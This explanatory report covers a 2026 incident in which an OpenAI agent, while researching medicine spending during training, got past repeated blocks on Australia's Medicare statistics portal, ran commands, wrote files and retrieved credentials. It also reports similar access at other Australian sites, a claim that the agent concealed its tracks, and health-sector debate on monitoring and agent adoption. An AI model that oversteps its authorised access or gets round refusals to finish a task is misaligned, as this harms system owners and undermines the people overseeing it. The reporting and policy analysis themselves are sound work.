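# What the 2026 Medicare portal breach means for AI in health care

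## What happened at Australia's Medicare statistics portal?

In June 2026 an artificial intelligence (AI) agent belonging to OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where the Australian government publishes figures about its public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent as part of its own training and testing, and had asked it a question about spending on medicines. The company found the intrusion in August and notified the agency that runs the site in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach two weeks later. It may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the agent reached any patient's records.

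An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions, such as running searches, filling in forms or executing code. Unlike a plain chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent uses the result of each action to choose the next. This makes agents useful for research, where the first search seldom turns up the right table. A refusal from a website is also a result that the agent uses to choose its next action. It might give up, look elsewhere or try to get round the refusal, depending on the model's training and the limits its developer has set.

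### Two schemes called Medicare

Australia's Medicare scheme, which began in February 1984, is open to all citizens and permanent residents and pays all or part of the cost of most medical treatment, according to the encyclopaedia article *Medicare (Australia)*. The federal health department manages the scheme, and Services Australia handles registration and claims. More than 1,400 general practices now "bulk bill" all their patients, which means they charge the government and the patient pays nothing, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Stronger Medicare and aged care* page.

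The United States also has a federal programme called Medicare, but it mainly covers people aged 65 and over and has no connection with the Australian portal. A leak of Australian Medicare claims, by contrast, could expose almost anyone in a country of 27 million people, so a headline about a Medicare hack was bound to cause alarm there.

The portal is much less sensitive than its name suggests. Researchers, journalists and anyone else can download figures from it without identifying themselves, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). It publishes aggregate data, meaning totals and averages over many people, with no row for any one patient. A visitor can learn how much the government spent on a type of medicine, but not who took it.

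### What the agent was doing there

During training and testing, OpenAI gives its models research questions on many subjects, which they are supposed to answer from published statistics. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's description of the question in this case, which was how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was experimental, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. The company ran it without the full set of safeguards used in its public products.

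That question can be answered without patient records, by dividing a total by a number of residents. But the model had difficulty finding the figures, and it seems to have tried elsewhere before the Medicare portal. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) is a timeline that Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, compiled from nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages. It reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics body. The emails became public on 23 November, when Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, tabled them in parliament at a senator's request.

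In the transcript of his New York *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Albanese says the agent again met obstacles at the portal, describing "repeated blocks" that it found a way around. It "didn't accept no for an answer, if you like", he told reporters. This persistence came from the agent's ordinary loop of acting, checking the result and acting again, rather than from stubbornness, and it continued past the point where a human researcher would have given up or called someone.

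The weakness was in the public page where visitors request reports. The agent found that the server would carry out instructions sent through that page, without a private account or password. It then read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, retrieved aggregate statistics, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI maintains that the model did all of this to find the spending figure it had been looking for at the start. If that is right, the agent was still pursuing its original, harmless task and was not trying to steal anything, though nobody had authorised the means it used.

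### From access to announcement

Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the incident at the time. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then reviewed its old training and testing runs, billions of them by its own count, and only then found the Medicare incident. The company has publicly dated the discovery to mid-August. According to the tabled documents, its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August Australian time (11 August in the United States).

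Much of the confusion over dates comes from the time difference, since the agent ran for an American company on a server in Australia.

| Event | Date in the United States | Date in eastern Australia |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into the portal | 18 June | 19 June, around 4–5am |
| OpenAI's security team has the incident on file | 11 August | 12 August |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 9 September | 10 September, 2.42am |
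| Services Australia finds the email | 10 September | 11 September, 2.12pm |
| Services Australia confirms the flaw | 14 or 15 September | 15 September |
| Albanese announces the breach | 23 September | 24 September |

OpenAI's agent accessed the portal on 18 June, and OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August (both US dates). OpenAI then knew for about four weeks before it emailed the agency on 10 September (Australian date). Press reports usually put the total delay at 84 days, but that figure mixes US and Australian dates. Using either country's dates throughout gives 83 days.

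OpenAI says it waited those four weeks because it wanted to finish investigating and then give each agency a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), a statement published on 28 September.

The way OpenAI gave notice annoyed the government as much as the delay did. OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email, signed off "Best", to an inbox where members of the public can report security problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting. The email arrived early on a Thursday morning, but staff checked the inbox only once a day and found it on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. On Monday, Services Australia's cybersecurity staff began checking whether the flaw was real.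 They confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September with the help of penetration testers, specialists who test an organisation's security by attacking its systems. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, the same day.

The news did not reach the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator until nine days after the email. OpenAI had offered in the email to brief the agency's security teams and supply evidence, but Services Australia first contacted the company for details on 22 September, twelve days after the email. These delays were shorter than OpenAI's, but the email described a working way into a government server, and a malicious attacker who had found the same flaw would not have reported it.

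The government has since made a similar criticism of itself. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but did not suit this new kind of incident. Officials were unsure how novel the event was, so they treated it for some days as a technical flaw to fix, and the wider policy questions reached ministers late. The review also found the timeliness and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate".

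### Where the accounts agree and where they part

OpenAI and the Australian government agree that an OpenAI model entered the portal without authorisation in June while researching medicine spending, that it reached material the public could not see, and that OpenAI gave notice late and badly. Both also say there is no evidence that the model reached any individual's medical records, though Albanese added that investigations were continuing. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister while Albanese was abroad, went further, telling reporters that no individual's medical data had been accessed and that the impact was "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

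An early disagreement over whether the agent wrote files has mostly been resolved. Albanese said on 24 September that it had written files to an internal server. OpenAI's first public account mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names, so Novaknown reported the claim about written files as uncorroborated. But OpenAI had already told Services Australia about the test file in its email two weeks before, and on 28 September it publicly acknowledged that the model "wrote files". The number of files is still unclear, because the email describes one small test file, while Albanese and the later OpenAI statement both use the plural.

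Credentials, meaning passwords, keys and anything else that lets a person or program log in, are a more serious matter. OpenAI told Services Australia in the email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed any. Less than three weeks later, in its public statement, the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The change may well reflect further investigation, since OpenAI was still going through its records. Of the items listed, only credentials could have turned a minor breach into a major one, because a password from a statistics server may also open a system that does hold patients' records. The best evidence that this did not happen is Albanese's statement that there was no sign of a broader compromise of the Services Australia network.

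Marles went further and said that the system had not been "in any way compromised". That seems inconsistent with OpenAI's own description, in which a model ran commands on the server and took internal files from it, though Marles may have meant the wider Medicare system and not the portal. Some press reports make the breach sound worse than it was. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes the portal as "containing private information", whereas Albanese said that it held non-sensitive statistics. The description is accurate if "private" covers program files and settings that the public was not meant to see, but many readers will take it to mean patients' details.

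OpenAI also told Services Australia in its email that it had found no sign of the model deleting data or setting up lasting access, which intruders often do to stay hidden or to return. OpenAI based this finding on its own records, and within weeks it revised another finding from the same email. An independent check would have to use evidence from the server.

On the day he disclosed the breach, Albanese announced a forensic investigation of the server, with help from the Signals Directorate. Its results have been slow to emerge. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review but released neither the findings nor the report, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) noted at the time. The review has since appeared on the department's website. According to its executive summary, the incident's importance lay "less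 in its immediate cyber impacts" than in what it revealed about Australia's preparedness. This is consistent with limited damage, but the summary leaves unclear which credentials the model took and how many files it left behind.

### The other Australian sites

The Medicare portal was the most serious of several cases. In its statement of 28 September, OpenAI named three other Australian bodies whose websites its models had used in June, and the conduct it described varied a good deal.

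Agents collected aggregate statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare through outside browsing and download services, and queried the data behind the institute's charts. They also tried to get past access controls but failed. OpenAI believes everything they downloaded was already public.

At Victoria's Department of Health, agents came across an exposed access key and used it to query the reporting system of the Victorian Agency for Health Information. They retrieved settings and aggregate survey results. OpenAI is uncertain whether this counts as a breach and says it depends on what the agency meant to leave open.

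The third body, the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, is not a health agency. Its public crime map gives each visitor's browser credentials so that the map can load its data. A model sent requests through the map and received configuration details, logs and information about the website, but no records of individual crimes.

No individual's records were found in any of these cases either, but these incidents make it harder to treat the Medicare breach as a one-off caused by a single faulty server. OpenAI says its agents tried to get around access controls at two health bodies, succeeding at one, and used easily accessible keys or credentials at two other sites. The outcome at each site seems to have depended mostly on how well it was defended.

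OpenAI notified Services Australia and the Victorian health department on 10 September, the crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, the day of Albanese's announcement, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026).

By 10 October OpenAI had given notice of a sixth Australian government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). On 6 October Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised again before the parliamentary committee on artificial intelligence and said that the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to". OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the same hearing that it had searched its own transcripts and found no unauthorised dealings with Australian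 government systems.

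## How did KFF and others in health care read the breach?

The breach took place at a statistics website rather than a hospital, and there is no evidence that it exposed any patient's records. Health care commentators still began discussing it within days, mainly because hospitals had begun using their own AI agents. The commentators drew quite different lessons from it.

### KFF asks about guardrails

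KFF is a US organisation that publishes health policy research, polls and news. The first series of its weekly podcast, *The Business of Health with Chip Kahn*, is about AI. On 29 September 2026, five days after Albanese announced the breach, KFF released an episode called *What Should Health Care Do About AI’s Lack of Guardrails?* (2026). A guardrail is a technical limit, procedure or rule meant to keep an AI system within its permissions.

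KFF called the breach "another concerning example of AI agents going rogue". It then said that hospitals already use "these same kinds of AI systems" for billing and scheduling and, increasingly, for decisions about patients. The case for treating the breach as a hospital problem depends largely on the phrase "same kinds". But a hospital's scheduling agent could be broadly the same kind of system as OpenAI's experimental model and still behave very differently.

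Kahn's guest was Stephen Klasko, a physician who used to run a health system. Klasko now works with AI developers through the investment firm General Catalyst and is chief executive of the Health Assurance Foundation. In KFF's summary of the conversation, which lasts just over an hour, Klasko says there is time to act but rejects a "pause" as the answer. The summary lists four of his recommendations:

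- a commission on AI in health, in the style of the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001
- a place for AI safety on the agendas of health system boards
- a "30-minute rule" for tackling rogue agents
- authority for frontline staff to "pull the plug"

KFF's summary gives Klasko's proposals without his reasons and doesn't explain the 30-minute rule, which could be a deadline for stopping an agent, for reporting one, or for something else. A deadline for stopping or reporting an agent would probably start only when somebody noticed it, so it would not have shortened the weeks in which the Medicare breach went undetected. A reporting deadline could still have shortened OpenAI's delay in telling Services Australia.

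Letting frontline staff shut down an AI agent makes more sense for a hospital's own agents than for an intruder. A billing clerk who sees the hospital's agent making strange changes could stop it without waiting for the IT department. Nobody at Services Australia could shut down OpenAI's agent, and staff could at most have taken the portal offline.

A commission might help more in cases like the Australian one. The US Congress gave the original 9/11 commission the power to demand documents and testimony. Similar powers would be useful here, since outsiders have had to rely heavily on OpenAI's own records.

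Klasko rejected a pause while some heads of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown. He works for an investment firm, which gives him a commercial reason to prefer almost any other remedy. But there is also a practical argument for his position, since a pause in building new models would leave hospitals with all the agents they had already installed.

Kahn's series had already covered the regulation of AI in health care, and the breach mainly gave it a new example. In *Guardrails for AI in Health Care* (2026), two months before the breach became public, Kahn interviewed the Stanford professor Michelle Mello about who should make the rules. In the episode just before Klasko's, Joe Grogan, a former White House domestic policy adviser, argued that the wrong kind of regulation may threaten health care AI more than too little regulation. In the episode just after Klasko's, Kahn asked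 Martin McKee, a professor of European public health, whether regulation could be an answer where a pause could not.

For an earlier episode, Kahn had collected guests' answers on what kept them up at night about AI in health care. KFF's summary of those answers mentions deepfakes, misinformation, bias and the loss of human connection, which are mostly worries about what AI tells people or how it treats them. After the breach, Kahn and Klasko instead discussed how to stop an AI system that was taking actions by itself.

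### A failure of monitoring

The trade press covered the story before KFF did. On the day of Albanese's announcement, Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reported that the agent had accessed both public and non-public data. By the following week, concern had spread beyond Australia. Law360's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Healthcare Braces For Impact* described an industry "taking a beat" as more agents broke out of their sandboxes, the closed environments where developers run software they do not yet trust.

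Robinson (2026), in *OpenAI’s Medicare Incident Raises Health Security Questions*, explained that hospitals run many interconnected systems, including patient records, laboratory software, medical devices and pharmacy platforms, so an agent looking for another route has many places to try. Robinson argued that health organisations therefore have to understand how an agent behaves during a task, as well as what the task was.

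Robinson's main source was Findlay Whitelaw, a security adviser at the cybersecurity firm Exabeam. Whitelaw asked how an organisation would know that an agent had exceeded its authority, and how quickly it would find out. The organisation cannot answer either question from the agent's instructions. "We need visibility into what it actually does", Whitelaw said, adding that the delay in finding and reporting the incident strengthened the case for independent monitoring and clear accountability.

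The facts of the breach support much of this. Nobody reading OpenAI's question about medicine spending would have expected a break-in. The agent's actions were much more revealing, but no person or program checked OpenAI's record of them in time, and Services Australia did not notice the agent's commands either.

Monitoring has limits, though. The agent got into the portal early in the morning, Australian time. An alert that staff read later that morning would have cut the delay from months to hours, but the agent would already have been inside. To prevent the access, a monitoring system would have had to block the agent's commands as they arrived.

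Monitoring also requires a clear definition of what access is allowed. For example, if the agency had never decided what to leave open in the Victorian reporting system, no monitoring product could determine whether OpenAI's models breached it.

Exabeam sells software that looks for unusual behaviour by people and programs on a network, so Whitelaw was recommending roughly what the firm sells. That may explain the emphasis, though it doesn't make the advice wrong. Fixing the flaw in the portal's public page beforehand would have kept out both OpenAI's agent and human attackers, even without monitoring.

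In *Transparency, accountability and data protection*, Hall (2026), a data protection specialist at Bellevue Law, drew lessons from the breach. Data protection law mostly covers information about identifiable people, and investigators have found no sign that the agent reached any such information. The breach seems a better lesson in transparency and accountability than in data protection, given how long OpenAI took to notify the agency whose server its model had entered.

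### Agents that nobody approved

In *Health care's emerging risk*, published in Axios on 5 October, Bettelheim (2026) reported on a different worry, that agents are entering health organisations without approval, and used the breach as one of two examples. The article drew on a survey for the digital security company Imprivata, in which 72% of health industry leaders said people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal sign-off from IT.

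When a hospital approves software, it normally decides what that software may access. If a department skips approval, its agent may end up with broad access to health records, billing and messages without anyone weighing the risks. Bettelheim reports that such an agent could remove information, change passwords or modify doctors' orders.

The other example, from a hospital in Ontario, Canada, fits this worry well. In 2024, a meeting-transcription agent made by Otter joined a physicians' meeting through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. The agent did its usual job without breaking into anything, but it should not have been in that meeting. It also disclosed patients' health information, which OpenAI's agent is not known to have done.

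The Medicare breach fits less well. Services Australia never deployed OpenAI's agent, so a stricter approval process at the agency would have made no difference. OpenAI was running the agent deliberately, but nobody had authorised what it did at the portal.

These problems can occur separately. A hospital might properly approve a billing agent that later takes an unauthorised action, while a doctor might bring in an unapproved note-taking tool that does only what its maker intended. An inventory of every agent in use at the hospital would help with the note-taking tool but would do little about the billing agent, which would already be on the list.

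Bettelheim also repeats a claim by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that OpenAI's agent appeared to try to conceal its tracks. If true, this would make the breach much more worrying, because an agent that hides its actions could defeat the monitoring that Whitelaw recommends. Bettelheim's one-line summary doesn't give enough support for the claim. In an email to Services Australia, OpenAI reported no sign of deleted data, though an agent could hide its activity in other ways.

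Sean Kelly, an emergency physician and Imprivata's chief medical and growth officer, suggested a "moat of credentials" that would let an agent do only a particular task and only for a specified time. He called this approach "almost a case of guilty until proven innocent". Imprivata sells products that control who can log in to hospital systems, so here too the remedy resembles what the company sells. But Jaren Day of KLAS Research, which rates health care technology and does not sell such products, made a similar point. Day said that health organisations need to know what agents can access, what they may do and who is monitoring them.

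Cost is a problem for all of these proposals. Bettelheim notes that rural hospitals, with tight budgets and overworked staff, may need AI the most and could be especially vulnerable. They are also probably the least able to pay for new monitoring and access controls, or for staff to run them.

### Advice from hospitals' and doctors' associations

Some advice from health care's professional bodies looks like a response to the breach but was not prompted by it. In May, a month before OpenAI's agent reached the portal, Alabdulkarim (2026) warned hospital boards on the American Hospital Association's website for trustees that AI is becoming part of health records, imaging systems and networked medical devices, which gives attackers more targets. A successful attack could disrupt a hospital, bring penalties from regulators and harm patients.

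So Klasko's proposal to put AI safety on board agendas was not entirely new to American hospitals. But Alabdulkarim had warned about attacks on AI systems, whereas at the Medicare portal an AI system broke into an ordinary website. A board that had asked only whether its own AI tools were secure would have missed that danger, which even a hospital with no AI faces.

In October, the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, released a framework for governing AI agents. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, presents it as part of a wider effort by industry groups to issue guidance in the absence of federal regulation. Three weeks had passed since Albanese's announcement, which is very little time for a large association to write a framework, so the AMA had probably already begun work on it for other reasons.

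### Wachter's case that people are the bigger problem

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), thinks rogue machines should not be health care's biggest worry. *Healthcare's Alignment Problem* (Wachter, 2026) starts from the Hugging Face break-in and a tweet by Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, so it responds to the wider alarm about AI that autumn rather than to the Medicare breach, but its argument still bears on how much attention hospitals should give to agents that break in.

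In AI safety, an AI system is aligned if its values, or at least its behaviour, match human values. Wachter accepts that a misaligned AI could alter patients' histories and prescriptions, or kill people by interfering with pacemakers and insulin pumps. But he writes that "healthcare's bigger alignment problem isn't about rogue machines". Patients, clinicians, hospitals, insurers, manufacturers and governments have always wanted different things, and an AI system has to serve somebody's wishes.

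Economists call this the principal-agent problem. An agent makes decisions on behalf of someone else, the principal, and the two may have different goals. A doctor choosing a test for a patient is an agent. Insurance makes the conflict worse because a third party pays the bill and has its own views about which tests are worth having.

Wachter then argues that most clinical decisions have several defensible answers. The designers of a tool that recommends one of them have to choose how much weight to give cost, benefit and risk. Individual doctors make such choices too, but their choices vary. A widely used AI tool would apply the same values to a great many patients, and the doctors using it might not realise that anyone had chosen them.

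One of the essay's examples is a 45-year-old man with a week of back pain and no worrying symptoms. Guidelines advise against an MRI scan, which is expensive and more likely to raise a false alarm than to find anything important. An AI tool might recommend the scan anyway if it was designed to protect the hospital from lawsuits, or if it was designed to increase the hospital's income and the hospital earns a fee for each scan.

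A harder example is an imaginary Alzheimer's drug that costs $250,000 a year and slows the disease by several months. A tool that considers only the patient would recommend it every time. Wachter thinks that a whole system run on this principle would head for bankruptcy, but that a tool with cost-effectiveness as its default would soon provoke talk of "AI death panels". (The phrase "death panels" comes from a false claim in the 2009 debate over US health reform, that officials would decide which patients deserved care.)

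For now, a doctor usually decides whether an AI tool's recommendation becomes an order. Wachter uses OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers medical questions, several times a day when working on the wards. It runs on his phone, outside UCSF's electronic health record (the software that holds patients' histories, orders, results and notes), so it cannot prepare an order for him. Once such tools are inside the record, their recommendations may become the default, and a busy doctor may simply accept them.

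Some evidence of the conflicts Wachter describes already exists. In *Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma*, Owens and Bettelheim (2026) connect his essay with two lawsuits against American insurers. In one, patients and their families accuse UnitedHealth of using a tool called nH Predict in place of doctors to predict when rehabilitation or nursing care should end. The company denies using it in coverage decisions. In the other, patients accuse Humana of relying on a predictive tool that imposed a standard recovery time on people who needed longer. Owens and Bettelheim also cite earlier research on a common hospital algorithm that was built around spending and could pass over high-risk Black patients who needed more care. Its developers later worked with the researchers to address the bias.

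These systems could cause the harm described without escaping anyone's control. If the allegations are right, they affected sick people directly, whereas OpenAI's agent is not known to have harmed any patient. Wachter's ranking therefore looks reasonable on the record so far, but it is weaker as a forecast. Insurers and hospitals have used predictive tools for years, while agents that can run commands on a server are new to them, so the lack of known patient injuries is weak evidence of what will happen once such agents are common.

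The remedies also address different problems. Owens and Bettelheim report that Wachter wants transparency, with tools offering clinicians several recommendations and explaining the trade-offs of each. This could help a doctor who is deciding about an MRI, but it would not have helped at the Medicare portal, where nobody was watching as the agent chose its next step. Whitelaw's monitoring has the opposite weakness. It would not flag a tool that nudges doctors towards profitable scans, because such a tool breaks no access rule.

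The two problems could meet in billing. Wachter says early evidence suggests that AI is raising health costs, mainly by helping hospitals and doctors "optimize" their clinical documentation, and that insurers are responding with their own AI. He calls this contest a "sideshow" because doctors' decisions drive most of the roughly $6 trillion the United States spends on health each year. He may be right about costs, but the contest matters more for safety. OpenAI gained nothing from its agent's break-in and had reason to be embarrassed by it. If a hospital's billing agent found a way around an insurer's checks, the hospital would make money from the unauthorised action and might be slow to find out how the agent did it.

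## Where are AI agents already doing hospital administration?

AI agents already fill in insurers' forms, answer patients' phone calls and help to process claims, at least in the United States, where most of the evidence comes from. They are less common than headlines about "AI in hospitals" suggest. Most adoption figures count software that makes predictions or drafts text but leaves the next step to a person. Bettelheim reported in October 2026 that 28% of health organisations in the Imprivata survey had agents in live use rather than on trial.

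That share may rise quickly. On 16 November, OpenAI released computer-use agents for health care, which operate ordinary software through the screen, as a human clerk would. The company is testing them with CVS Health and Cigna, both of which run large insurers, and with Abridge and Ambience, which make software that writes up doctors' conversations with patients.

### Predicting, drafting and acting

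Suppose a hospital needs prior authorization for a scan, meaning the insurer must agree in advance to cover it. A predictive model could estimate how likely the insurer is to refuse. A generative tool could draft a letter explaining why the patient needs the scan. An agent could open the insurer's website, fill in the form, attach the letter and submit the request.

The effect of a mistake depends on what the AI is doing. A bad prediction may lead staff to work on the wrong request. Whoever reads a bad draft before sending it can fix it, but when an agent submits a bad form, the error has already reached the insurer.

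People often group all of this software together. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *AI 101* (2025), a fact sheet on health care administration, uses the label "AI-enabled tools" for everything from scheduling and billing to clinical documentation. These categories also overlap in practice. Many agents use a generative model to choose their steps, and an ordinary scheduling program can act on a prediction by double-booking a slot when a patient seems unlikely to show up.

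A product can also change from one kind to another while keeping its name. In January, the trade journal AJMC (2026) described OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare as a workspace with templates for drafting discharge summaries, patient instructions and prior authorization documents. By November, the same product could click through health records and insurers' websites. A hospital that had approved it as a drafting tool would have had good reason to review it again.

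### What the adoption figures count

The most thorough data on American hospitals come from a yearly technology survey by the American Hospital Association. The US government's health technology office, ASTP, funds the survey and used it to track predictive AI (ASTP, 2025). It defines predictive AI as statistical or machine-learning models that classify people or give them a risk score, such as the chance that a patient will miss an appointment.

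Other researchers used the same survey to count hospitals with generative AI built into their electronic health records, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* explains that the market research firm Eliciting Insights used a looser standard, counting any health system that used at least one AI application of any kind. Of these surveys, only Imprivata's counted agents separately.

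| What the survey counted | Who answered | Year | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI in the health record | 2,080 hospitals | 2024 | 71% used it | ASTP |
| Predictive AI for billing | 1,587 hospitals already using predictive AI | 2024 | 61%, up from 36% in 2023 | ASTP |
| Predictive AI for scheduling | The same 1,587 hospitals | 2024 | 67%, up from 51% in 2023 | ASTP |
| Generative AI in the health record | 2,174 hospitals | 2024 | 31.5% used it; 24.7% planned to within a year | Becker's Hospital Review |
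| Any AI application | 120 health systems | 2026 | 75% used at least one | Fierce Healthcare |
| AI agents | 250 health security and AI strategy officials | 2026 | 28% in production; 44% piloting or testing | Bettelheim |

The billing and scheduling figures cover only the 71% of hospitals that had predictive AI. Multiplying them by 71% gives a rough share of all hospitals, about 43% for billing and 48% for scheduling.

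According to ASTP, some of the largest changes came partly from hospital chains adopting a tool across the whole chain, so the striking growth doesn't necessarily reflect hundreds of separate decisions. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. About half of eligible hospitals responded to the survey, and ASTP weighted their answers to correct for the kinds of hospital that were less likely to reply.

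These federal figures are now two years old. Laurent (2026) still had to use them in a September review of hospital AI surveys for the software company IntuitionLabs. The American Hospital Association (2026) has kept its AI questions in this year's survey, so newer data should follow. The two-year gap matters a lot for agents because it includes 2025, which Kimberly Powell, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, called "an absolute breakout year for agentic AI".

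Counting pilots can make adoption look higher than it is. Eliciting Insights reported that 59% of health systems used an AI application in 2025. Another survey it ran that year with the Healthcare Financial Management Association found 71%, according to *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance* in Becker's Hospital Review. The higher figure includes pilots, which may explain much of the difference, though the surveys also had different samples.

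Software vendors give more dramatic numbers. Epic, a leading maker of electronic health records, says that more than 85% of its customers use its AI, according to *Healthcare AI market heats up* in Becker's Hospital Review. That figure covers all of Epic's AI, so it is weak evidence about the use of agents. Epic has also announced Agent Factory, which lets health systems build their own agents without writing code. Locatelli (2026), in *Claude computer use in healthcare*, writes that the start-up Asteroid runs thousands of computer-use agents in health care every week, eight times as many as six months earlier. This is good evidence that one vendor's business is growing fast, but not of how many hospitals are involved.

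### How far to trust the Imprivata survey

The 28% figure covers health organisations of various kinds and agents used for any purpose, so the share of hospitals with an agent in the billing office could well be lower. Respondents expected agents to become more independent, and 88% said agents would do clinical and administrative work with at least some autonomy.

The more alarming finding, that 72% of health leaders reported deployments without formal approval from IT, covers "AI tools or agents", as Bettelheim reports it. A respondent who knew of one doctor tidying up letters with an unapproved chatbot could have agreed, even at an organisation with no agents. The figure is also a share of leaders, so it doesn't mean that 72% of agents lack approval. It is separate from the combined 72% who have agents in production (28%) or are piloting or testing them (44%).

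When ASTP asked hospitals who was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, 66% named a dedicated committee or task force and only 41% named IT staff. If hospitals treat agents the same way, some agents without IT approval may have been approved by a committee.

Reporting widespread unapproved agents also helps Imprivata sell its access controls, which now include a product for AI agents. The survey was not a reaction to the Medicare breach, since *Healthcare’s agentic AI boom is outpacing governance* (Hughes, 2026) covered it on 17 September, a week before Albanese's announcement.

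### Billing

A hospital bill in the United States usually begins with a clinician's notes. Someone reads them in the electronic health record and chooses standard codes for the patient's diagnoses and treatments. They add the patient's insurance details, put everything on a claim in the billing system and send it to the insurer. If the insurer refuses to pay, someone reads the reason and either corrects the claim or appeals.

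Software can help with any of these steps. A predictive model might flag claims the insurer is likely to refuse, and a generative tool might draft the appeal. An agent could carry out the whole sequence, but it would need to read the health record and the insurer's replies, and it would make changes in the hospital's billing system and to the claims the insurer receives.

OpenAI's November release made several of these steps accessible through ChatGPT. It included more than 20 plugins that connect ChatGPT to other companies' health software, according to *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT for Healthcare* (Pennic, 2026). One, from PenguinAI, deals with medical coding. Others come from Availity and Stedi, whose networks carry claims between health care providers and insurers.

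Insurers are using agents on the same claims. Aetna, which CVS Health owns, has launched the second generation of what it calls an "agentic claims advisor" and reports that the tool cut claims processing time by more than 20%. Faster processing helps hospitals waiting to be paid, but the figure doesn't show how many of those claims were denied.

### Scheduling

Amazon Connect Health, a service that Amazon sells to health care providers, is an example of a scheduling agent. When a patient calls to move an appointment, the agent verifies the caller's identity by asking questions and checking the answers against the electronic health record. It then looks at the clinic's calendar, offers some times, cancels the old appointment and books the new one. It reads both the health record and the calendar, but only needs to change the calendar.

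The American Hospital Association's *Amazon Introduces Agentic AI for Health Care Providers* (2026) reports that Amazon's identity check was generally available in March, while its voice appointment management was still in preview, meaning customers could try it before its full release.

Rock Health's *Will agentic AI expand access—or widen gaps?* mentions similar products from other companies, including athenahealth's agents, which communicate with patients around the clock, and Transcarent's new scheduling tools. It notes that phone calls remain important for people with lower literacy and for many people on Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. These patients are less likely to benefit from a better app, so an agent that answers the phone at night could help them more than most health technology does. The agent would have to understand them, however, and Rock Health sees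 voice-based AI as both an opportunity and a risk to equal access.

Most of the scheduling software in the federal survey is probably much simpler than an AI agent. A model that predicts missed appointments counts towards the 67% figure even if a receptionist makes every booking.

### Prior authorization

Hospitals deal with insurers twice over the same treatment. Prior authorization comes before the patient receives care, while claims review usually comes afterwards and determines whether and how much the insurer will pay, according to Medicare Rights Center, quoting KFF. The hospital's paperwork is therefore closely linked to the patient's coverage. KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026), a chapter of its Health Policy 101 guide, discusses AI in administration and coverage together, along with the stakes for people who depend on public and private insurance.

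OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) uses an MRI scan as its example. The information that the insurer needs may already be in the patient's record, but a member of staff still has to find it and enter it in a separate website. With a computer-use agent, the task would go roughly like this:

1. The agent opens the patient's record and finds the clinician's recommendation and the reasons for the scan.
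2. It opens the insurer's portal and finds the right form.
3. It copies the relevant details into the form and attaches any supporting notes.
4. A member of staff checks and submits the request, or the agent submits it if the hospital allows that.
5. The agent later looks up the insurer's decision and notes it in the patient's record.

The agent reads both systems and can change them. It works through the screen because many health records and insurers' portals lack a suitable API, a direct connection that lets one program exchange data with another. The hospital can therefore automate the task without waiting for the insurer to rebuild its website.

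OpenAI and its four partners are applying the agents to authorization requests, referrals, discharge planning and contact with patients between visits. *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026) describes this work as testing, so it is too early to count it as routine use. But anyone with access to OpenAI's health care products, including individual clinicians, can already use the underlying capability.

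OpenAI published test results with the release. Physicians designed simulated tasks based on the inbox in a health record, where messages from patients and colleagues arrive. In one task, the model had to read a child's fracture notes and weight records, then draft a message to the carer with ibuprofen instructions and cast care advice. It left the message unsent and a separate chart note unsigned so that a clinician could check both.

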